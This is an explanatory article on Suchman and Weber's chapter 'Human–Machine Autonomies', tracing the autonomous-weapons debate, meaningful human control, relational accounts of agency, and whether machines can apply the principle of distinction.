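# Suchman and Weber's "Human–Machine Autonomies" and the debate over autonomous weapons

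## The weapons debate the chapter entered

*Human–machine autonomies* (2016) is a book chapter by Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Both authors work in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and give meaning to science and technology. They aimed to strengthen the case against automating weapons by widening the unit of analysis from the weapon alone to include the people, devices and procedures around it.

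Suchman and Weber joined a public debate that was less than four years old. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and within days the US Department of Defense issued its own policy on them. In spring 2013, a UN investigator and a small British campaign group supplied much of the vocabulary that diplomats used in Geneva a year later.

### How officials defined the weapons

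The investigator was Christof Heyns, a professor of human rights law at Pretoria who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), the term "lethal autonomous robotics" covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further human intervention", where "engage" means attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has almost the same wording, but refers to intervention by "a human operator". Human Rights Watch, which wanted the weapons banned, accepted this definition too, so the two sides agreed on what they were debating. The Pentagon kept the definition in its 2023 revision but dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, though an operator is still by definition a person.

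Both definitions place autonomy in the weapon, which selects and engages targets, and mention the person only as someone whose help it no longer needs. Heyns wrote explicitly that what mattered was the robot's autonomous "choice" of target and of lethal force. He put "choice" in quotation marks and warned that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will or moral agency. He nonetheless placed machine autonomy on a scale, from the remotely piloted drone with a human "in the loop" to systems with humans "out of the loop".

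Supervised weapons fall between them, with a human "on the loop" who watches and can override the weapon. Heyns doubted that the override was worth much, because a machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot access. In that case he counted the weapon as autonomous, even if it nominally allowed an override. The Pentagon also classed supervised weapons as autonomous, because they can attack without further input once someone has switched them on.

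The Pentagon defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. The class includes some homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it activates. The same missile fired with less care would seem to count as autonomous. That is odd, since the definition otherwise depends only on the weapon, and it gives some support to Suchman and Weber's view that autonomy is an effect of a whole human–machine configuration. Heyns came near the same difficulty when he conceded that people would stay in a "wider loop", setting the robot's goals and deciding when to activate it.

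Heyns also separated autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured, predictable setting, while an autonomous one can work in an open and changing setting, so nobody can fully predict what it will do there. Some weapons already in service were hard to classify as one or the other. The Phalanx gun on US warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. South Korea's sentry robots on the border with the North had human operators but also an "automatic mode". Israel's Harpy searches for radar emitters and destroys them. Heyns listed all of these but held that no one had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. A year later, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, cited the Harpy as a deployed weapon that needs no human approval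 of its specific targets.

### The principle of distinction

International humanitarian law limits how wars may be fought and protects people who are not fighting. Its principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Killing that would be murder in peacetime can be lawful in war, but only because the person killed belongs to a class of people whom the law allows an enemy to attack. A soldier or machine that cannot tell who belongs to that class cannot rely on that permission. Suchman and Weber took as their premise that the legality of killing in war depends on being able to tell combatants from non-combatants. The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, also depends on this ability, since no one can weigh harm to civilians without first knowing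 who they are.

Heyns thought that sensors were inadequate, that robots did not understand context, and that programmers would have difficulty turning the law's language about non-combatants into code. A robot would struggle to establish that a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Insurgencies add to the difficulty because fighters without uniforms can be identified only by their conduct, which somebody has to interpret. In one of his examples, a machine must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. These judgments require what the military calls situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening in the place where one must act. Suchman and Weber observed that situational awareness was becoming more problematic just as armies were spending more on automation.

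Heyns also took the arguments for autonomous weapons seriously. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once to stay alive, whereas a robot can move closer and hold its fire until the stranger shoots. Robots also do not panic or take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Defenders of the weapons wanted to judge them against the soldiers they would replace, which Heyns admitted is "not always a very high standard". If machines complied with the law better than soldiers, there might even be a duty to use them.

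The case for a robot that shoots second covers an enemy who reveals himself by firing, but it does little for a wounded man or one with his hands half raised, where the machine must recognise that a person has just stopped being a lawful target. Heyns himself argued that some weapons might meet the law's standards in some settings, such as a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield, and would fail in others. He asked states to adopt national moratoria and the UN to convene a high-level panel.

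### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from the treaty article obliging states to review new weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), published in the same month as Heyns's report, was a commentary on British policy. A minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought firing this way could be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed the legal principles.

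Article 36 replied that a promise of human control means little until someone says how much. A person always sets some parameters of a mission, so on a loose enough reading every weapon is under human control. Hence the adjective. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep informed, deliberate and accountable control over the use of force, and that nominal oversight should not pass for it. The group set out minimum requirements:

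- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for what follows.

The control also had to cover each individual attack. The group argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and context.

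Article 36 also objected, more fundamentally, to the ministry's description of distinction and proportionality as problems "difficult for a machine to solve", as if they had solutions. Article 36 saw them as rules that people choose to obey when they could do otherwise, and held that the law gets its force from that choice. This argument would hold however much sensors improved, while the one about surrendering soldiers might not.

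The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. UNIDIR noticed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" and speaking of control over weapon systems, or over their "critical functions". If designers can exercise control in advance by making a system reliable and predictable, nobody needs to be present when it picks a target, whereas control over each attack requires someone to be there. UNIDIR was not very concerned about the vagueness, pointing out that humanitarian law also leaves "unnecessary suffering" undefined.

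### The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2016

The diplomatic debate took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons there on 13–16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* puts attendance at 87 countries. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, also by campaigners, describes meaningful human control as the main common ground, with a consensus emerging around it. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) quotes a more reserved line from the chair's report, that many speakers stressed that the notion "could be useful". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, France and the United States thought it was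 too early even to define the weapons.

At the same meeting, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who favour a ban, proposed a demanding standard. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change in it, time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, analysts at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thought this standard unrealistic. They wrote that commanders have lacked a perfect live picture of the target since at least the catapult, and that a stone can't be called back once it has left a sling.

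Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started instead from what armed forces already do. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a human command for each shot, while operators decide when to switch the systems on, set their rules and supervise them. Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, with operators trained to control it effectively.

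To show what fails the test, they borrowed an example from earlier writers. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon, but doesn't know the target or the reason for firing.

A standard drawn from present practice will naturally approve most of it, and Horowitz and Scharre said openly that states would reject any other kind of standard. It is doubtful that this settles the matter. Article 36 had raised the same ship-mounted anti-missile systems as an unsolved case, complaining that British doctrine set no limits on targets or surroundings that would keep each attack under meaningful control. The two proposals share the idea of informed action by a person, but they disagree about defensive guns that fire repeatedly under supervision, which Horowitz and Scharre counted as controlled.

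Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement about the purpose of the concept of meaningful human control. Some people saw it as a guide to designing and using weapons in compliance with existing law. Others wanted a new legal requirement, under which a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful because no human meaningfully controlled it. The strongest motive for the second view was the fear of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible. As a real example, they cited the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

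The third round of informal talks, in April 2016, produced more refinement than agreement. Roff and Moyes's briefing paper for delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), traced the concept of meaningful human control to two premises: most people find a machine that applies force with no human control unacceptable, and pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not control in any real sense. They wanted control built in before a war through design and training, exercised during attacks, and enforced afterwards through accountability. They thought exactly where to draw the line would be a political decision. Suchman also spoke at this meeting, on whether a machine could ever apply the principle of distinction.

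Just Security (2016), a law and policy forum, said that definitions and human control were as unsettled as they had been two years before. The delegates recommended a formal group of governmental experts, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the treaty's review conference set one up in December 2016. The chapter came out in August of that year, between the recommendation and the conference.

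### The authors and their volume

Suchman, an anthropologist, recounts in *Openings* (2018) that she was looking for a multinational corporation to study for her doctorate when she arrived, more or less by luck, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She stayed twenty years, observing how people actually use machines and working with the engineers who designed them. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) grew out of that work. In 2000 she moved to Lancaster University in England and turned to US military technology, in which she felt implicated as an American citizen. She had already helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1983, out of concern about computers in the control of nuclear weapons, as she mentions in her briefing for the 2016 talks, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016). She also belonged to ICRAC, the group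 whose standard Horowitz and Scharre had dismissed, so she wrote as a party to the dispute. Weber, professor of the sociology of media at Paderborn in Germany, studies robotics and technoscience, the close entanglement of modern science with technology.

Their chapter is on pages 75–102 of Bhuta, Beck and colleagues' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Cambridge University Press, 2016). The book grew out of a workshop held near Florence in April 2014, three weeks before the first Geneva meeting. Lawyers wrote much of it, and Heyns wrote the opening chapter. Suchman and Weber's chapter is in the part on "meanings of autonomy and human cognition under automation". It follows one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey on human supervision of weapons and one by Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini on the autonomy of technological systems.

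Suchman and Weber's working definition differs slightly from the official ones. It covers weapons in which the automation of identifying targets and opening fire will "preclude deliberative human intervention". One should not make too much of the wording, since Suchman described a very similar definition in her Geneva paper as following Heyns's. But a weapon that can act without a person is different from an arrangement that leaves a person no chance to deliberate, and telling them apart requires looking at more than the weapon.

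## The chapter's argument that autonomy is a relation

Suchman and Weber begin by treating military automation as the result of particular practices in which people can still intervene, not as an inevitable "advancement". Their argument has four steps: a history of the idea of autonomy in artificial intelligence, a close reading of a Pentagon planning document, an account of agency from feminist scholarship, and a conclusion about responsibility. They set these out in a long abstract, which the geographer Derek Gregory posted on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, in *Crossing the line*. The account below relies on that abstract, the publisher's summary and Suchman's other writings, not on the chapter's full text.

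### Self-steering machines

In the Enlightenment picture, very roughly, a person is a self-contained individual who thinks before acting, and whose actions are therefore their own. Suchman and Weber argue that two fields of engineering undermined this picture and then reproduced it in machines.

The older field is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off to close the gap, and measures again. A homing torpedo corrects its course in much the same way. Both seek a goal without anything like a mind, and cyberneticists thought that a person reaching for a glass relied on the same kind of loop. If so, purpose can belong to a circuit that runs through a person, an instrument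 and their surroundings, and it is hard to say where in it the decision happens.

According to a text that Schultz (1999) posted to the nettime mailing list, Wiener applied cybernetics to automated anti-aircraft fire, torpedoes and guided missiles, but refused to do military research after the war. The same text describes a tension in his thinking, because he also tried to imagine the cybernetic machine "in the image of a humanistic self". This fits Suchman and Weber's account, in which a theory that had broken the individual down into loops of signals produced a new individual, the self-regulating machine. Their reading is open to dispute. The sociologist Andrew Pickering, for example, sees cybernetics as a real break with the modern separation of people from things.

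Behaviour-based robotics dates from the mid-1980s. Earlier robots such as Shakey, which engineers in California built in the late 1960s, sensed a room, made a model of it, planned a route and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin (who later proposed the "ethical governor") and others gave up the central plan. They gave robots simple behaviours, such as backing away from an obstacle or heading for a light, and connected each one fairly directly to sensors and motors. The robot's surroundings trigger some of these behaviours, and a rule settles conflicts between them. Such a robot can cross a cluttered room without a map of it.

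On this view, intelligent action comes from a body meeting its surroundings, yet people still credit it to the robot alone. Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, gives an example of what they miss. Researchers at MIT put a sociable robot called MERTZ in a lobby for a week to see how well it recognised faces and picked up words when passers-by interacted with it. Suchman studied a video that some visitors had made and saw that the interaction depended heavily on the visitors, who behaved in the cartoonish way the robot needed, then turned to each other to laugh and puzzle over it. The researchers' graphs showed little of this.

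According to *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, roboticists came to use "autonomy" for performing tasks independently, whereas philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals. The two groups therefore cannot easily debate whether a machine has it. Suchman and Weber don't think that even people have autonomy as individuals. Similarly, Bächle (2023) writes in *The age of machine autonomy* that machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but that humans may not be either.

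### The Pentagon's roadmap

Suchman and Weber illustrate this history by examining the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), a 25-year plan for drones and other uncrewed machines. Garamone (2013) reports in *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* that the Pentagon sent the plan to Congress in December 2013.

One of the two epigraphs of *Human–machine autonomies* comes from this plan. The Pentagon wrote that research is "advancing from a state of automatic systems requiring human control" towards autonomous systems that decide and react without human interaction, but didn't mention who is advancing it. In the next sentence, the department promises to "carefully consider the implications of these advancements", as if it were only observing research that it funds. The plan also sets a timetable for progress in autonomy, with "today's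 state" lasting until 2017, a middle term from 2017 to 2022, and a long term "beyond 2020" that overlaps with the middle term.

In the Pentagon's terms, an automatic system follows a path set from outside and corrects for small disturbances. An autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal, even in unpredictable situations. The Pentagon also treats autonomy and remote control as opposites, so an aircraft under remote control is not autonomous. This definition leaves little room for a machine that gains autonomy through what people do around it.

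Yet the page that describes autonomous systems as choosing their own behaviour also describes the people involved. Teams of operators and developers create and test the algorithms, and staff must keep updating the software through manual analysis. Automation is "only as good as the software writer and developer", and the goal of an autonomous system is still "human-directed". The Pentagon was also inconsistent about the machines. It called goal-directed action in unpredictable situations their special feature, but two pages later, in a passage on ground robots, it said that autonomous systems "require highly structured and predictable environments", a description that fits what Heyns called automatic machines.

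The idea of the self-contained individual is also easy to find in the plan. The Pentagon wrote that algorithms "must act as the human brain does", and an Army research alliance summed up its five problems as "think – look – move – talk – work". The Pentagon itself called this shorthand anthropomorphic.

The plan dates from a time of shrinking budgets. Funding for uncrewed aircraft in the 2014 request was 33.4% lower than the year before, and the Pentagon wanted autonomy partly to save on staff, for example by having one operator control several aircraft. The planners don't seem to have thought that the outcome was fixed. They wrote that the relevant question was which functions suit which level of automation, and admitted that specific pathways to greater autonomy had yet to be identified. But they also reported that people kept asking *when* the military would field systems without a "man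 in the loop", which assumes that it will. The technologist Ramez Naam went further in a magazine article from AFCEA, an association for military electronics. He called the Pentagon's campaign to take the man out of unmanned systems "inevitable", while worrying that such machines would tempt the United States into more conflicts.

In her 2016 Geneva briefing, Suchman quoted a different edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2011), which covers fiscal years 2011 to 2036. In that edition, the department cited "dramatic progress in supporting technologies" as a reason to expect unprecedented levels of autonomy. Both editions call the ability to pursue goals in unpredictable situations a "significant improvement in capability".

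The Pentagon later presented autonomy alongside human–machine collaboration. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) lists both among the four themes of the roadmap's 2017–2042 edition. Some technical researchers had also objected to the vocabulary. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, responded to a report by the Pentagon's science advisers by discussing widespread misconceptions about such systems. One can therefore share much of Suchman and Weber's suspicion of the word "autonomy" without accepting their theory.

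### Agency as an effect of practice

That theory concerns agency, the capacity to act. Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher and former professor of theoretical physics, denies that agency is something anyone has, though people ordinarily think that a person has it and a hammer lacks it. Suchman's essay *Agencies in Technology Design*, written before the chapter, takes as its epigraph Barad's statement that agency is "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world".

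Barad reached this view through the physicist Niels Bohr. On her reading, an object and the apparatus that measures it form a single whole, which she calls a phenomenon. The apparatus makes a "cut" within the whole that separates the observed thing from the means of observing it. A different apparatus would make a different cut. The relation therefore comes first and the separate things come out of it, an idea Suchman calls "slightly mind-bending".

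One of Suchman's examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. Before an operation, a patient's own body keeps the patient alive. As the anaesthetic takes effect, practitioners, machines and routines together take over that task step by step, and the body resumes it afterwards. In between, the patient is highly dependent but still communicates through bodily signs that the anaesthetist must read. Neither the machine nor the anaesthetist alone keeps the patient alive.

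Another example is a civil engineer designing a highway interchange for a new bridge near San Francisco. She knew the place from walking around it, reading reports and attending community meetings, and she used this knowledge to make sense of the drawing on her screen. The software in turn let her do things she could not have done by those other means. The line between user and tool also moved as people worked. Suchman cites Susanne Bødker's observation that people normally work "through" a computer interface, but that the interface becomes the object of their work when something goes wrong.

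Suchman also asks whose work a description leaves out. Margun Aanestad studied keyhole surgery, in which surgeons see inside the body through a camera and video monitors. Nurses, most of them women, became more central to making this arrangement work, but others still saw them as marginal to the operating theatre. Suchman writes that when such labour is hidden, "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified".

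The boundaries people draw can exclude others altogether. In her lecture, Suchman discusses a 2010 *New York Times* caption that described remotely controlled armed robots as "helping to keep humans away from danger". "Humans" here means the soldiers at the controls, not the people the robots would shoot at.

In Geneva, Suchman applied the idea to weapons. She told delegates that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible, and that different configurations make different actions possible.

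This claim has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, what people and machines can do depends on the arrangements they are part of. Hardly anyone would deny this, since a pilot can't fly without an aircraft. On the strong reading, which is Barad's, people and machines do not exist as separate agents until a relation produces them. The hospital and office cases support the weak reading well, but they don't establish the strong one, because someone could accept every detail of them and still believe that the anaesthetist was a separate agent before the operation. The case against autonomous weapons seems to need only the weak reading, plus a view about which arrangements are acceptable. The examples also differ importantly from a launched weapon, because the anaesthetist and the engineer can keep correcting what happens, whereas the people who programmed a missile may no longer be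 there to do so.

### Who must answer

Suchman and Weber end by asking readers to recognise that human and machine agency are inseparable in contemporary war. They also want politics, law and ethics to mark out human agency and responsibility, which is in tension with the first demand. Their model is feminist work that critiques a category while recognising its effects. For instance, a scholar can show that people created the division between men's and women's work, and still need that division to explain who earns what.

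Suchman (2015), in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, combines the two demands in one sentence. She writes that there is an urgent need to put human deliberation back at the heart of matters of life and death "precisely because" human capacities for action are increasingly inseparable from technology. The conclusion doesn't follow from inseparability alone. Someone could accept the premise and infer that human deliberation is already half mechanical, so automating the rest would be no great loss. Suchman and Weber also need the idea that people make these arrangements and could make them differently. Barad supplies this idea in the chapter's other epigraph, writing that "We are responsible for the world of which we are a part" because we help to shape the practices that produce it.

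An obvious objection is that if agency is spread across people and machines, no one can be held responsible. If a weapon kills a family, the commander might say that the strike resulted from sensors, code, intelligence files and training, that no single part caused it, and that nobody is therefore to blame. Suchman's earlier essay does little to answer this argument. Suchman wrote there that accountability is not "a matter of identifying authorship in any simple sense" but of understanding what an assemblage of people and things brings about, and for whom. That may be good advice for software designers, but a court trying a war crime has to name someone.

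The chapter's second demand provides a better reply, because it separates how an action comes about from who must answer for it. A full description of the strike will mention many people and things, but deciding who must answer for it means applying a rule made by people. Courts do this all the time without first locating agency in one place. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, and an anaesthetist may have to answer for a patient's breathing even though machines and colleagues shared the work. The commander's speech may accurately describe the strike and still be no defence. In Geneva, Suchman drew a practical test from this, which is to ask what conditions a given configuration provides for human responsibility and accountability. She said this is where meaningful human control becomes crucial.

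The reply is sound, but it does not explain why the law should draw its line between humans and machines. If people make boundaries, they could draw this one elsewhere. The law already treats a company as a person for some purposes. The natural answer is that only humans can understand an accusation, give reasons or suffer a punishment, but this appeals to human attributes, which is awkward for Suchman and Weber because they have just argued that agency is not an attribute. They might say instead that human accountability is a historical achievement worth defending, which would be consistent with their theory but would need its own argument.

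The reply also leaves open which humans should be held responsible. The candidates include the programmer, the official who bought the weapon, the commander who ordered its use and the operator who switched it on. The volume's editors devoted two later parts to new frameworks for collective and individual responsibility, so they evidently considered the question unsettled.

The reply also gives no reason to ban the weapons. If rules assign responsibility, a state could keep an autonomous weapon and hold whoever deploys it responsible for everything it does. To rule this out, Suchman and Weber would need another premise, for example that it is unfair to blame people for an attack they had no chance to think about, or that blaming someone afterwards is a poor substitute for thinking beforehand. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the claim that autonomy is a relation.

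### An illustration: the LRASM test

A missile test shows what the relational account adds and where its limits are. The example comes from Gregory, who quoted a *New York Times* report on the test next to the chapter's abstract in *Geographical Imaginations*. An American B-1 bomber launched an experimental Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) off southern California. Pilots on the bomber directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it "severed communication with its operators". It then "decided which of three ships to attack", in the newspaper's words, and struck an unmanned 260-foot freighter.

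The missile is the subject of nearly every verb in this story. A description of it as autonomous leaves out at least these human decisions:

- Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose to develop the missile, and Lockheed Martin agreed to build it.
- Engineers settled which features of a ship the software would look for, and how it would choose between several ships.
- The planners of the test chose the area and made sure that the target had no crew.
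- The bomber's crew launched the missile and directed the first half of its flight.
- Somebody either planned the break in communication or decided that the missile should carry on if one occurred.
- Officials classed the missile as semi-autonomous and kept its method of choosing targets secret.

The newspaper mentions only some of these, but a test of this kind could hardly take place without the others.

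Either side can use such a list. The Pentagon, which argued that humans were sufficiently represented in the missile's targeting decisions, could cite it as evidence. Every weapon involves people if one counts broadly enough, which is why Article 36 had thought a bare promise of human control worthless. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a member of ICRAC like Suchman, called the missile "artificial intelligence outside human control". Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, said it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line".

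Settling this disagreement depends less on how many people were involved than on whether anyone who could still have stopped the missile knew which ship it was about to hit. According to the newspaper, nobody could intervene after the halfway point.

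## What Suchman and Weber conclude about human control

The view that autonomy belongs to a human–machine configuration leaves open how much control people need over a weapon and whether they can have it. Suchman and Weber answered these questions separately and reached different conclusions. In April 2016, four months before the chapter appeared, Suchman told diplomats in Geneva that no machine could lawfully choose human targets, so people must keep that decision. Weber argued in 2024 that people may lack real control even when they approve every target. In 2025, Suchman extended the demand for control from weapons to the decision to go to war.

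### Why Suchman thinks distinction cannot be coded

The Geneva briefing concerns weapons that select human targets, including vehicles and buildings with people inside. Suchman set aside defensive systems that react to "unambiguous signals" from an uncrewed device, which would seem to exempt most of the anti-missile guns that Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre disagreed about. The exemption is harder to apply to the Patriot, which armies also use against missiles, because the aircraft it shot down in 2003 had people in them.

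Suchman's argument starts from how people follow rules. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which a soldier will have to apply an order, so the wording leaves room for the soldier to work out on the spot what it requires. Suchman calls this "strategic vagueness" and sees it as a strength, because a competent person can apply a loose rule to a case that its writers never imagined. She made the same point about plans in general in her 1987 book. In her account, a machine's designers have to specify the conditions for each action unambiguously and in advance.

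The law does not supply such a specification for civilians. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires "common sense", and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Like Heyns, Suchman pointed out that sensors can't pick out fighters who wear no uniform. Recognising people by their face or walk requires a database of known people or a profile, and profiles produce false matches. Opponents also work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Suchman concluded that engineers cannot encode the principle of distinction, that autonomous weapons therefore violate humanitarian law, and that states should prohibit them.

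Suchman did not think testing could remove the difficulty. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield, by distinguishing two senses of reliability. Engineers can verify that software meets its specification, but only repeated trials in realistic conditions, or experience of real use, can show whether the specification fits the conditions the software will face. Suchman thought neither was possible for complex, deadly weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are now testing it on the battlefield.

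The premise about specification fits older software better than machine learning. A neural network learns to recognise tanks from labelled pictures, not from a written definition. Suchman anticipated this objection in a footnote, where she answered that learning systems still depend on data in a specified format. She has a point, since people have to label the pictures, and they may label someone a "combatant" when the picture doesn't support that judgment. But soldiers have no codable definition of a civilian either, so the lack of one doesn't show that a machine can't do the task. Her stronger argument is that a person's status depends on the situation, much of which cameras don't record.

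A weapon can be lawful even if it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. An artillery shell cannot, but the people who fire it are supposed to have made the distinction. Suchman's argument therefore counts against a weapon's legality only if no person has made the distinction for that attack. Some writers hold that people can make it before launch by limiting where and when a weapon may operate.

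### What machines can now recognise

Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was "no empirical evidence of progress" in giving machines the situational awareness that distinction requires. Suchman (2025) repeated the assessment with few changes in *Il/legal War*. For military hardware, at least, recognition has plainly improved. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reports in *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* that one system detects Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds. Martyshchenko, reporting for Radio Svoboda, quotes a speaker who marvels that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a frame around it when the operator may not see it at all. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones.

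Finding a vehicle is different from knowing whether it is legal to attack. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman accuses advocates of precision weapons of confusing a weapon's relation to its designated target with that target's relation to the law. Better aim makes a weapon more likely to hit its target but does not affect whether attacking that target is legal.

An attack in Syria in 2019 illustrates the difference. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, quotes a survivor, Barakat, as saying that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive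 press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software's better detection led to the deaths of two civilians.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. This doesn't show that Maven increased it, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms is still secret, as Shabibi's parallel article *Maven's dawn* (2026) notes.

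More recent tests support this conclusion. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI asked leading AI models to find targets in drone and satellite images, and the models often marked civilians. These were general-purpose models, and one trained for the task might do better. Just Security reports that the protective emblems of medical and relief workers appear to be missing from the data used to train military models, and that testers therefore don't check for them. This failing looks fairly easy to correct because an emblem is a visible sign, but civilians such as three labourers in a van don't carry one.

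Suchman described the coding of distinction as "at best an unsolved problem" and said that she thought it unsolvable. The evidence so far supports calling it unsolved but can't support calling it unsolvable, and machines' progress in recognizing objects is a reason to be wary of predicting their limits. A ban on present weapons could be justified solely on the grounds that the problem is unsolved, but it would then be open to revision.

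### Time, and where autonomy begins

The briefing also contains an argument that would hold even if recognition improved. Judging a situation takes time, and faster automation leaves less of it. Suchman worried more that autonomous weapons would make human control impossible than that they would bypass it. Her precedent was "launch on warning", the policy of firing nuclear missiles once sensors report an attack, which leaves only minutes to decide whether the report is true. For the same reason, she thought "human–machine teaming", a common proposal for keeping people involved, works only if designers leave people enough time to judge the situation, which limits how much of the rest they can automate.

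This worry has since become common. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports a coalition's warning that a human "in the loop" may end up "rubber-stamping" attacks. The coalition pointed to nearly 2,000 targets struck in Iran within 48 hours, which works out at about one every 86 seconds. That average shows how much checking a campaign at this pace would demand, but not how long anyone considered each target, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

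Suchman told the diplomats that autonomy belongs to configurations, but in an appendix to the same paper she called it "a discrete system indicator rather than a matter of level or degree", which seems to make it a property of the weapon instead. The two statements are consistent if "system" means the whole configuration. On this reading, a configuration is either autonomous or not, depending on whether its design requires human control over the selection and attack of targets.

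This is harder to square with what she wrote about time. Suppose that an operator has ten minutes to reject a target, and that later versions of the system allow one minute, then ten seconds, then one. The design requires human control throughout, yet by the end there is none worth having. Suchman partly met this difficulty by defining the necessary control as "the possibility of making a deliberative judgment" about whether targets are lawful. But that possibility shrinks by degrees, and it depends on how many targets arrive as well as on the design. In *Il/legal War* she used a graded scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

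1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey thought that only the first level, and possibly the second, provides the minimum for meaningful control. A treaty can set a sharp limit on such a scale, much as a law sets a speed limit. Its drafters would then be deciding how much deliberation to require, rather than discovering where autonomy begins.

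### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In 2024, Weber and Jens Hälterlein examined this middle part of the scale in a study of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to link a new fighter jet, drones and other aircraft through a shared data network. Its planners expected the system from around 2040. The Fraunhofer research institute FKIE and Airbus had set up a working group on the project's ethics in 2019. The designers developed the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation in which operators use drones to find enemy air defences, to show what human control could look like in practice.

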